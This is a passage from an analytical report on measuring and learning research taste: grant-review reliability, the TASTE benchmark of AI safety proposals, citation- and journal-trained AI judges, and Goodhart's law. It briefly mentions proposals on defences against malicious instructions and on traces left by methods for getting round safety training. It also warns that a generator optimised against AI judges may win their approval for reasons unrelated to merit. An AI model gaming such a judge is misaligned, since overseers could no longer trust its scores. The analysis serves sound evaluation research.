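A bias is easiest to measure when an experimenter can change its cause without changing the work. A developer can test experts for status bias by swapping the names on the work, and can prevent most of it by removing the names. Bias from an expert's closeness to the topic is nearly as easy to measure, because the same proposal can go to near and distant experts. Boudreau and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for an evaluator's distance from the topic and general harshness. This puts near and distant experts on the same scale, but it doesn't show which of them were right about the average proposal.

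A bias against novelty is harder to correct, because novelty can't be removed from a proposal without changing the proposal itself. Boudreau and colleagues suggest telling evaluators about their likely biases and giving them an objective measure of each proposal's novelty. A developer could go further and add points to the scores of novel proposals. But the fair number of points depends on how the rejected proposals would have turned out, which nobody knows, and an agent could earn the bonus by pairing unrelated topics.

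Fashions and assumptions that a whole field shares are the hardest to find. Experts from other fields may notice some of them, though they have their own. If everyone qualified to judge a proposal holds the same false belief about what matters, their scores will agree, and citations may agree with the scores for as long as the belief lasts. Only a measure of value that doesn't depend on their opinions could reveal the mistake.

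Such a test is possible in principle, at least for novelty. A funder could support a random sample of its most novel proposals and a random sample of the others, regardless of the reviewers' opinions, and compare the results. A modest trial might be enough to compare average results if the funder could measure them fairly, but comparing rates of rare successes would take a far larger one. If novelty raises the chance of a hit from 1% to 1.4%, as it did for Wang and colleagues' papers, the funder would need about 12,000 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

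## Can discussion and averaging make expert judgement reliable?

A developer who needs more reliable judgements than one expert can give could average the scores of several experts, or have the experts discuss their differences before settling on a score. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the effect of averaging on reliability. The effect of discussion is harder to assess, because people who have just talked to each other tend to agree more whether or not they have learned anything.

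### How many reviewers would it take?

If one review has a reliability of *r*, the number of reviewers *k* that brings the average up to a reliability of *R* is

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

For the common threshold of 0.75, the formula simplifies to 3 × (1 − r) / r. Hesselberg and colleagues apply it to earlier studies of grant review, in which a single review had a reliability of 0.17 to 0.37, and calculate that each application would need 6 to 15 reviewers. The table adds a stricter target and two other values for the reliability of a single review: 0.08, implied by Forscher and colleagues' data on anonymised NIH applications, and a hypothetical 0.25.

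| Reliability of one review | Reviewers for 0.75 | Reviewers for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 35 | 104 |
| 0.17 | 15 | 44 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.37 | 6 | 16 |

If scores follow bell curves and one review has a reliability of 0.25, a single reviewer choosing between two random proposals will agree with a very large panel about 67% of the time. Averaging nine reviewers' scores raises this to about 83%. That improvement takes nine times as many reviews and still leaves about one choice in six wrong by the large panel's standard.

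A learned judge is trained on verdicts pooled across many proposals, so developers need this many experts per proposal mainly when they test it. If only one expert judges each test pair, a low score could be due to the learned judge's errors or the expert's.

### Can feedback make each reviewer more reliable?

Improving individual reviews would take less effort than adding reviewers. To reach a reliability of 0.75, 12 reviews must be averaged if each has a reliability of 0.2, but only 7 if each has a reliability of 0.3.

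Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, tried this at the Foundation Dam, one of the four Norwegian funders in the later study. They randomly assigned 42 reviewers to two groups. One group received two one-page reports comparing each reviewer's scores with the whole committee's. The second report arrived while reviewers could still change their scores. The control group received a single report on how the whole committee had scored.

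The individual reports had no detectable effect on how closely reviewers agreed about quality. On a ten-point scale, two reviewers of the same proposal in the individual group differed by an average of 2.2 points in 2017, before the reports, and 1.9 points in 2018. In the control group, the difference fell from 2.0 to 1.8. Agreement about which proposals were eligible for funding rose from 86% to 93% in the control group but hardly changed in the individual group. The team had no plausible explanation for this and suspected an artefact.

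The reliability of the average of three reviews did rise across the programme, from 0.33 to 0.43, which corresponds to a rise from about 0.14 to 0.20 for a single review. But every group in the trial received some feedback, so the rise might have come from the reports, from the reviewers' extra year of experience or from a different set of proposals. Even at the higher level, a reliability of 0.75 would have required about 12 reviewers per proposal.

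The reports mainly showed reviewers whether they were harsher or more lenient than their colleagues, and differences in harshness cause little of the disagreement at these funders. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Sattler and colleagues, in which an 11-minute training video raised reliability from 0.61 to 0.89, but participants were matching written criteria to points on a scale, not reviewing proposals. Training can apparently teach people what a score of 7 means, but getting them to agree on which proposals deserve a 7 is a different problem. With only 42 reviewers, the Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

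### Agreement inside the room

Agreement after a discussion can mislead, as the panel meetings in Pier and colleagues' experiment with 25 NIH applications show. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement was 0.08 among individual reviewers and 0.67 within panels, but −0.05 between panels. Panel members moved towards one another's views but not towards those of other panels. Panels that spent more time discussing how to use the scoring scale converged more.

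All 25 applications were strong, so agreement between panels would have been low anyway, but the contrast with the 0.67 is still striking. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that people may converge because they defer to a senior colleague or anchor on the first score they hear. A fair test of discussion therefore has to compare the group's verdicts with those of people who didn't take part.

### The TASTE experiment

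Baig and colleagues made that comparison when they built TASTE, their benchmark of AI safety proposals. They started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic and two other organisations had written for a four-month fellowship. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added other questions. One question asked what research would help when defences against malicious instructions do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. The model wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automated filtering reduced them to three per question, leaving 135 proposals across 45 questions.

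Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, giving every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and then both members revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often the two people in the other pair shared each researcher's preferences between proposals for the same question.

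| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Experienced researchers working alone agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Only verdicts that followed a discussion and were made with strong confidence were clearly better than chance, at 68%.

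The initial agreement was probably so low partly because the three proposals for each question had been selected from 80, so they differed less in quality than three chosen at random would have (range restriction). In the bell-curve model, 53% agreement corresponds to a reliability of about 0.09 for one researcher, and reaching 0.75 would require averaging the judgements of about 29 researchers.

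It is less certain that discussion caused the improvement from 59% to 68% among strongly confident verdicts. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, 30 of them involving the preferences of one researcher, and a gap of nine points between samples this small could easily be chance. Discussion may also have changed which verdicts were reported with strong confidence. A researcher whose partner disagrees has a reason to report less confidence, so the verdicts that remain strong will tend to be ones that two people already share. Discussion would then be useful for identifying the clear cases, but it would not have improved anyone's judgement of the others.

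Baig and colleagues also compared discussion with simple averaging. When they averaged a strongly confident researcher's original scores with the partner's, agreement with outsiders was 57%, no better than the 59% for the researcher alone. They take this as a sign that discussion adds information that the separate scores lack. But under the bell-curve model, averaging two people's scores would raise agreement only from 59% to about 61%. The 44 comparisons in this test were too few to detect that increase, so the result is weak evidence against averaging.

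A developer can also combine discussion and averaging by having several pairs discuss a proposal separately, then averaging across the pairs, which are still independent of one another. Baig and colleagues cite work by Navajas and colleagues in which discussion in small independent groups made a crowd collectively more accurate.

### What the filtering throws away

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also allowed pairs of proposals from different questions, which gave them many more to choose from. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which reduced the set to 92 pairs built from 50 proposals. Outside researchers agreed with an estimated 77% of the labels.

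That figure describes unusually clear cases. The 135 proposals can form 9,045 pairs, and TASTE contains about 1% of them. Nearly three quarters of the researchers' scores were a 2 or a 3, so two-point gaps were rare. Among pairs from the same question, only about a fifth of the comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence. Requiring a two-point gap as well raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but left only 18 of the 285 comparisons.

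Judges agree more often when the gap between two proposals' scores is large, even if the judges are no better. Suppose that two judges' scores correlate at 0.3. If one judge's scores for two proposals differ by half the standard deviation of such differences, the other judge will prefer the same proposal about 56% of the time. If the scores differ by two standard deviations, the judges will agree about 74% of the time.

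The 77% also depends on which pairs are in the benchmark. Other ways of applying the cap would have given between 70% and 82%. Four proposals still appear ten times each, and without them the benchmark shrinks to 52 pairs and agreement falls to about 70%. Each label comes from a single researcher, and two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels. On the other hand, the two proposals in a pair were often scored by different outsiders, which adds noise because people use the scale differently. Baig and colleagues note that agreement was 83% where one outsider had scored both proposals, though only 50 pairs allow that comparison.

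Other evidence on whether confident people agree more is mixed. *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of how to test AI systems that evaluate other AI agents, had three people compare each pair of outputs. On a scale where 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.55 for the 41 pairs about which all three felt certain and 0.27 for the other 109. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, one human rater's labels matched an AI judge's no better on the 31 items where that person was most confident. This result concerns agreement with a model, so it doesn't directly contradict the first, but it suggests that developers should check whether confidence is informative before they filter by it.

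### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what will happen, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
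| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions and ignorance of earlier work make up 37% of the total. A conversation can fix most of these in minutes, and clearer proposals or more reading time might prevent many of them. The shares are rough because a model did the sorting from its own summaries.

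Differing expectations are harder to resolve. Two researchers may both understand a proposal and still disagree about whether its method will work on future AI systems. An experiment could show who was right, but they have to judge the proposal before anyone runs it. Baig and colleagues recommend having researchers review only proposals from their own narrow areas. However, specialists disagreed more than other reviewers in the Norwegian grant data, which gives some reason to doubt that this would help.

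No experiment can settle a disagreement about values. In one discussion, two researchers disagreed about a proposal to check whether methods for getting round a model's safety training leave detectable traces. One favoured it because it was a simple first step. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. They understood each other's reasons and agreed to disagree. Averaging scores would produce a stable number, but it would depend on how many people with each view the developer had recruited.

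### How well do models predict the verdicts?

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 at 58%. The lowest score was 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so only Fable 5 was above chance, and only narrowly, and the ranking means little. Small changes in the task also affected the scores. In the main test, models had to predict a particular researcher's scores. When Claude Opus 5 was asked for its own opinion instead, its score rose from 51% to 62%.

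The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to the question behind each proposal. Both people and models received instructions to judge the ideas themselves, not how well they answered the question. Fable 5 got 69% on pairs from different questions but only 31% on pairs from the same question. In same-question pairs, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% in different-question pairs. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

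The models also seem to have had useful information that they didn't use. Baig and colleagues separately asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences but hardly at all with the models' own. The models mostly chose the proposal they judged more important, and their judgements of importance predicted the researchers' choices poorly. Unlike the evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' medical experiment, these researchers apparently liked novelty, though their instructions told them to penalise ideas that existing papers had already covered.

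Some readers objected that TASTE compares people and models unfairly. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it with a colleague, which is little time for a considered opinion. The models had no partner and no web search. The scores don't show how models compare with researchers working alone, because nobody measured how well researchers predict these 92 labels before any discussion. Longer reasoning may partly make up for the lack of a partner, since a model can use it to question its first impression. It raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but did not reliably help the other models. The gap between people and models is also less certain than it looks. Without the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%.

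The scores cover models released up to July 2026, so they leave out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Results on other proposals suggest that newer models come closer to experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts rated 72 AI-generated research ideas from 12 fields. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals. Their scores correlated at 0.56, and the three best AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. An average is easier to predict than one person's scores, so a third expert of the same quality should correlate with it at about 0.63, which is higher than all three AI judges.

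In both studies the ideas came from AI systems of varying quality, six in one and nine in the other. A judge can do well on such a mixture by recognising the output of the weaker systems, which is much easier than choosing between the survivors of 80 attempts. So these results don't show that the newest models would do well on TASTE. Opus 5.5's lead over human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design doesn't show this either.

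Agreement among models is a poor substitute for agreement with people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, two frontier models from different companies had an agreement score of 0.60, where 0 is the level expected by chance, while the two human raters scored only 0.17. Every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a person. A panel of AI judges could therefore give very consistent verdicts that differ from human judgement.

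### How high could a perfect judge score?

No model could be expected to score 100% on TASTE, because some of the labels are mistakes. The agreement between researchers gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose that every pair has a hidden consensus answer, the one that most experts would give after enough thought, and that each researcher finds it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree if both find it or both miss it:

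agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If agreement is 77%, *p*, the chance that a researcher is right, is about 0.87. A model that always gave the consensus answer would match a researcher's label whenever the researcher was right, so it would score about 87%. A model exactly as good as one researcher would score 77%.

On the same assumptions, Fable 5's score of 60% means that it finds the consensus answer about 64% of the time. The score is lower because the faulty labels count some of its correct answers as wrong. A score well above 87% would be suspicious because it would suggest that the model had learned the labellers' personal habits. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' earlier scores, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, and the models' explanations often relied on which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

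The 87% depends on several assumptions.

- All pairs are equally difficult. If 54% of the pairs are so clear that everyone gets them right and the rest are pure guesswork, agreement is still 77%, but a perfect predictor would also score only 77%. Other mixtures give a ceiling between 77% and 87%.
- The researchers are equally accurate. The labels came from strongly confident researchers and the comparison scores from outsiders with any level of confidence. If the outsiders found the consensus 80% of the time, the labels would have to be right 95% of the time to produce the same agreement, and the ceiling would be 95%.
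- Mistakes are independent. If researchers tend to misread the same confusing proposal in the same way, they will agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and the true ceiling is lower.
- The estimate of 77% is accurate. Sampling error alone would allow a ceiling from about 80% to 92%, and more than that because the pairs share proposals.

The calculation also takes the consensus as correct by definition, so it makes no allowance for shared bias.

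Collecting more labels per pair would make the majority label more accurate. If three researchers who each find the consensus 87% of the time vote independently on a pair, the majority will be right about 95% of the time. Ordinary pairs would need many more votes. Agreement of 53% implies that a researcher working alone finds the consensus about 62% of the time, so it would take about 20 independent votes to match the accuracy of one confident researcher's label in TASTE. But 53% is so close to chance that even this estimate is uncertain. If the researchers were guessing about the typical pair, or were evenly split over what makes research valuable, there would be no consensus to find, however many people voted.

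## Can a model learn taste from citations and publication decisions?

Expert ratings of proposals are expensive, but publication decisions and citations already exist for millions of papers and cost almost nothing to collect. Although these judgements are noisy, a model trained on enough of them can predict the scientific community's overall opinion better than any one member can.

### How a model can outdo its teachers

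Suppose that most experts, after enough thought, would prefer a proposal that tests a claim directly to one that tests it indirectly, but that in practice each expert picks the direct test only 62% of the time. That is about how often individual researchers working alone seem to have reached the consensus in TASTE. A developer collects 1,000 verdicts, each from a different expert on a different pair of proposals, and about 620 favour the direct test. A model trained to predict these verdicts learns that the direct test has a 62% chance of winning. If the developer then asks it to choose, it picks the direct test every time, so it matches the consensus on every pair even though the experts' verdicts did so on only 62%.

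*Transcendence* (2024) proves a version of this result. It assumes an expert who answers at random with probability ρ and otherwise gives a best answer. If there are four possible answers and one is right, the expert gives the right one with probability (1 − ρ) + ρ/4 and each wrong one with probability ρ/4, so the right answer is the most common for any ρ below 1. Even an expert who guesses 90% of the time gives the right answer 32.5% of the time and each wrong one 22.5%. A model that learns these frequencies and always gives the most common answer will always be right.

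This requires many verdicts. In the example about direct tests, a majority of 11 verdicts would favour the wrong proposal about one time in five, but a majority of 101 would do so less than 1% of the time. Real proposals differ in many ways at once, and developers rarely have several verdicts on the same pair, so the model has to learn which features experts like by comparing thousands of different pairs.

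The experts' errors also have to be independent. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states this condition and adds that the model should face only the kinds of question its training covered. Both conditions are doubtful for research taste. If 62% of experts prefer the more fashionable of two proposals when the other is better, the model will learn to choose the fashionable one every time. It will always be wrong in these cases, whereas a single expert would be right 38% of the time. Pooling verdicts can therefore produce a judge that is better than its teachers where their errors are independent but worse where they share the same errors. The second condition is doubtful because an agent's most original proposals are the least likely to resemble the training data.

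### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues made the largest attempt to train a judge this way, using citations as labels. They started from 2.1 million papers published up to the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. About 83% of the resulting 720,341 pairs came from physics.

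The judge, an open-weight language model, read the titles, abstracts and publication dates of the two papers, wrote out its reasoning, and named the paper it expected to have more citations. Tong and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer, and then tested it on 1,000 pairs of papers it had not seen in training. They showed it each pair in both orders and gave credit only if it chose the right paper both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

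Training raised the best judge's score from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training for the task. With 1,000 pairs, that difference could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science. The results more firmly support the claim that a fairly small model can learn to match a leading one from free data. Some of the smaller judges improved for reasons unrelated to taste. The smallest rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but its starting score was so far below guessing that it suggests the model had mostly been choosing papers by their position.

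The test pairs were also unusually clear, since the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. By the earlier estimate, someone using reviewers' scores from the 2014 NeurIPS conference to pick the more cited of two random submissions would be right about 59% of the time. That would rise to about 67% if the papers' log citations differed by two standard deviations. The trained judge still looks better than that, but the reviewers weren't trying to predict citations, and Tong and colleagues did not test human experts on their pairs.

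A more basic problem is that abstracts usually report results, so this judge could often read that a method had outperformed the alternatives. High accuracy may partly reflect an ability to recognise work that has already succeeded.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether the judge's skill carried over to other papers and other kinds of verdict.

| Test of the 30-billion-parameter judge | Pairs | Before training | After training |
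|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in all fields, after training on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The results for 2025 show that the judge's performance didn't come only from memorized citation counts. On papers from the last four months of that year, which appeared after the underlying model's release, training still raised its score from 69.6% to 81.4%. But Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, when even the oldest 2025 papers had been out for less than 19 months, which is too soon to judge novel work fairly.

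The ICLR result shows that the judge can tell the papers reviewers rated highest from those they rated lowest, but it is no evidence that the judge can make the close choices on which committees disagree. Tong and colleagues dropped the submissions that reviewers disagreed about most or were least confident about, then kept only the top and bottom tenth by average rating. The median gap between the papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The gain in biology amounts to nine pairs out of 160 and could be due to chance.

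The judge may have improved on online attention because it learned something general about which work matters, or about which work gets noticed. Tong and colleagues paired papers linked to the same computer scientist, and separately paired papers on similar topics. Training still improved the score by 8 to 12 points, so fame and broad differences in topic can't explain everything the judge learned.

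### Ideas trained on the judge's scores

Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and wrote eight possible follow-ups, each with a title and abstract. The judge scored the follow-ups in a tournament, as described earlier. Training covered 4,000 papers.

Three AI models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), and no people, judged the ideas by voting on which of two would attract more citations. They chose the trained generator's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers dated from after the training period.

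About two thirds of this gain over an even split came from training against an AI judge of any kind, rather than from the citation data. When Tong and colleagues trained a generator against a judge that had never learned from citations, the generator still beat the untrained version 73.0% and 70.5% of the time.

The panel of three models predicted the citations of real papers correctly 84.4% of the time, which Tong and colleagues take as a sign that its votes on ideas are meaningful. However, the abstracts of real papers contain results, so the panel may be less accurate on untested ideas. AI judges also tend to agree with one another more than with people, so a generator that learns to score well with one may score well with the others for reasons unrelated to merit, and harder training would make that more likely. The experiment shows that a generator can learn to write proposals that AI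 models rate as more citable. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out the ideas, so it is still unknown whether the proposals would make better research.

### Learning from journals' decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to using citations because they take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and aren't available to anyone deciding whether to pursue an idea. Gong and colleagues instead trained models on which journals had accepted which papers, since that record comes directly from the people who decided what to publish.

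Their main test used 120 management papers published after June 2025. Experts sorted 19 journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited), and each tier supplied 30 papers. An AI model rewrote each paper as a pitch of 120 to 150 words that described the question, the gap in earlier work and the claimed contribution, but didn't name the journal or authors. The judges had to say which tier each pitch's paper came from. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers. Training the smallest model took about an hour on one processor. They also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers.

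| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading AI models | 31.1% |
| Best of the 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| Average individual editor | 36.2% |
| Editors' majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers' majority vote | 40.8% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

Each pitch received only 3.2 editor ratings on average, and the 41.6% excludes 31 pitches on which the editors' vote was tied. Larger panels might have done somewhat better. But the junior researchers' vote was no more accurate with about 21 ratings per pitch, so more raters alone would probably not have closed the gap.

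The choice of four exact tiers seems to matter more. The editors' agreement on exact tiers was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, it was 0.307. They apparently had somewhat similar views of which pitches were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. The AI models also had trouble separating the tiers, to an extreme degree. Six of the 11 never rated a pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of them in one tier.

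Comparing two pitches avoids the problem, because the judge doesn't need to know where one tier ends. When Gong and colleagues asked models which of two pitches was better, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 chose the one from the higher tier 84.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% for GPT-5.2 and 76.0% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had led GPT-5.2 by 24 points on exact tiers, but here it led by less than six. Much of what it learned from fine-tuning was therefore where the boundaries between tiers are, which is of little use to an agent choosing between its own ideas. No editors took this test, so it's not clear that the fine-tuned model would have beaten them.

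### Better taste, or better knowledge of journals?

A model can also find the right tier by recognising which journal would publish a pitch. Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven other social sciences, with 200 pitches each. The best fine-tuned models scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In psychology, a pitch's topic often indicates its journal. The "limited" tier includes journals on religion and on reproduction and infancy, the "fair" tier includes journals on ageing and happiness, and the "exceptional" tier is four general journals. A model could score well by learning that pitches about ageing belong in "fair", without assessing whether the ideas are good.

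The errors in economics fit this explanation, because the best model was weakest at the distinction that depends most on quality or prestige and least on subject. It recognised only 46% of the pitches from the five most prestigious general journals, and called most of the others "strong". It was right 97% of the time when it called a pitch "fair" and 91% of the time when it called one "limited". Those two tiers include specialist journals on economic history, health, population and agriculture.

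Gong and colleagues reply that leading AI models already know which journals are prestigious, so they should have beaten chance comfortably if surface cues were enough. Even a prompt that named lists of journals didn't close the gap. This is a reasonable point, but a model can know which journals are prestigious without knowing how this study sorted them. For example, the study's psychology list puts a journal on environmental psychology a tier above one on happiness, and a model would need labelled examples to learn that.

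When Gong and colleagues cut each pitch to between 40 and 60 words, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still scored 49.2%, compared with 55.0% on the full pitches. It therefore wasn't relying mainly on elaborate framing, though it could still have been using the study's topic, which remains clear in a short pitch. They also took the models trained on management and tested them in the other seven fields. GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% there and three smaller models averaged 32% to 33%, while leading models with no such training averaged 31% to 34%. A general ability to recognize good ideas should have transferred better than that. But taste may be specific to a field, so the result doesn't prove that the models had learned only about journals.

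The pitches may also have given away some findings. Gong and colleagues publish two examples. According to one, the study highlights a mismatch between the benefits of gaming skills and "actual hiring biases", and according to the other, the study reveals a "dark side" of family motivation.

The models probably learned a mixture of taste and journal knowledge, and journal knowledge seems to have contributed most to the highest scores. An agent trained to be rewarded by the psychology judge could learn to avoid ageing and religion, even when it had good ideas about them. A fairer test would be whether the judge can distinguish accepted from rejected submissions at a single journal, where differences in scope would matter much less.

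### TastyBench

*TastyBench*, a small benchmark from 2025, tried to remove papers' results before asking models to judge them. Its creators found 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. They ranked these by citation velocity, the rate at which each paper gained citations over its first 15 months. An AI model then summarised the core idea of each paper without its results, and other models compared the summaries in pairs. Each model's score was the correlation between the ranking produced by its comparisons and the citation ranking.

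Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. Asking directly which project would gain citations faster, instead of which to pursue, made no difference, so the low scores weren't just a result of the models judging by something other than citations. Longer summaries of the methods did not help much. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro was given each paper's full introduction and methods section, its score rose to 0.525. Those sections often discuss the results, so the increase adds to the suspicion that judges of finished papers benefit from knowing how the work turned out.

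*TastyBench* can't show how much of the contrast with Tong and colleagues' high scores is due to hiding the results. Its papers were much more alike than theirs, and all had been fairly successful, which makes them hard to rank. Reviewers' scores for accepted NeurIPS papers correlated with log citations at only 0.05, so human experts might have done no better than the models. With 38 papers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a modest skill.

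*TastyBench* lists several of its own weaknesses. Citation velocity may reflect a team's computing budget or fame, the papers are all published successes, and there is no human baseline. It concludes only that the models did not have superhuman taste. One reader suggested giving a model the state of a subfield at a fixed date, asking it for about five research topics, and comparing them with what researchers did next. *TastyBench*'s creators objected that this treats whatever a field does next as the right answer. *IdeaTaste* later used a similar design on a far larger scale, with the literature frozen at the end of 2025.

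### Learning from hindsight and from individual researchers

More recent work uses later evidence to improve a model's criteria for judging proposals. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a "student" model score quantum research proposals on six criteria, including novelty, importance and generality. The student received only information available when each proposal was written. A "teacher" model also received later evidence, such as results, follow-up work and citations, and used it to diagnose the student's mistakes. If the student had given a proposal high marks for novelty merely because it claimed to be new, the teacher could change the scoring guide to require evidence. Fan and colleagues kept a change only if it revealed no outcomes and improved the student's scoring of other proposals.

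This procedure turns hindsight into written rules that people can read and dispute, which is an advantage over a judge that only outputs a preference. But the rules can be no better than the later evidence they are based on. If that evidence consists of citations and reviews, the teacher will correct the student towards the community's opinion.

Fan and colleagues treat that opinion only as a starting point. They asked seven quantum algorithms researchers to make 15 comparisons each, then adjusted the weights on the criteria and added rules for each person. The researchers sometimes held opposite preferences about the same pair, typically when each proposal was better on a different criterion. This complicates the argument that a model can judge better than the people it learned from, because pooling their judgments corrects careless mistakes but only averages differences in values.

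The personalised rankings helped users find proposals that they went on to inspect, refine or pursue. This shows that the system had learned users' preferences, but not that those preferences were sound.

### Is the community's verdict the best standard available?

Researchers used citations to measure taste before anyone trained a model on them. *A Measure of Research Taste* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) proposed a citation-based score that rewards scientists for concentrating on influential work instead of publishing as much as possible. Tong and colleagues go further and argue that scientific taste should be judged by the community's verdict. They cite David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Immanuel Kant, who described taste as a shared sense that takes account of how others would judge. They argue that scientists express this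 joint verdict over many years by building on some work and ignoring the rest.

This argument has some merit, because no scientist has direct access to a paper's true value and any other standard would also need people to interpret it. The judgment of thousands of researchers who have tried to use a result contains information that no reviewer had. Gong and colleagues make a similar case for journals. Reviewers may barely agree with one another, but over decades their decisions form a fairly stable hierarchy, and a model can learn from the whole record.

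But a stable hierarchy doesn't show that the journals at the top publish the best ideas, because prestige also sustains itself by attracting good authors and readers. Hume also wanted critics with long practice who had freed themselves from prejudice, whereas a citation counts the same whether the citing author tested the work or just copied the reference from another paper.

A judge trained on citations or journal decisions therefore predicts how a community will receive a piece of work, and it would be just as accurate if the community were wrong. Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant approaches, and Tong and colleagues accept that influence can come late. Predicting reception is still an easy way to discard weak proposals. It is much less suited to finding good ideas that the community would undervalue, which may be where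 an agent with time to spare could add the most.

### What a test of real taste would need

A test of taste has to use proposals as they stood before the work began. Summaries of finished papers leave out the plans that failed, and can reveal how the successful ones turned out. The proposals should also be written after the model's training data ends, or that data may include the results.

Each choice must be between proposals on the same topic with similar costs, so that a judge can't succeed by recognising a fashionable subject or a familiar journal. Human experts should judge the same pairs from the same information. Neither Tong and colleagues nor *TastyBench* includes this comparison, and Gong and colleagues include it only for exact tiers in management. The test must also be large. It would take about 1,500 separate pairs per judge to reliably distinguish one who is right 60% of the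 time from one who is right 65% of the time.

The hardest requirement is a measure of success that doesn't simply repeat the opinion being tested. In *IdeaTaste*, for example, AI-written proposals reached only about 18% of the human level at matching the ideas that researchers published in 2026. Some of the unmatched proposals could have been good ideas that the field had overlooked, so experts rated a selection without knowing which proposals came from AI. They gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper, which *IdeaTaste* takes as a sign that these were weaker directions. That is plausible, but experts who shared their field's blind spots would have given the same ratings. Distinguishing between these explanations would take a randomized trial like the one suggested earlier for novel grant proposals.

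## What happens when an agent is optimized against a learned judge?

Most tests of learned judges use papers or proposals that nobody wrote with the judge in mind. Training an agent against the judge changes this, because the agent learns to produce whatever scores well, and a score that used to predict value may stop predicting it. This is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the law to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. The harm from optimization depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

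### Choosing the best of many proposals

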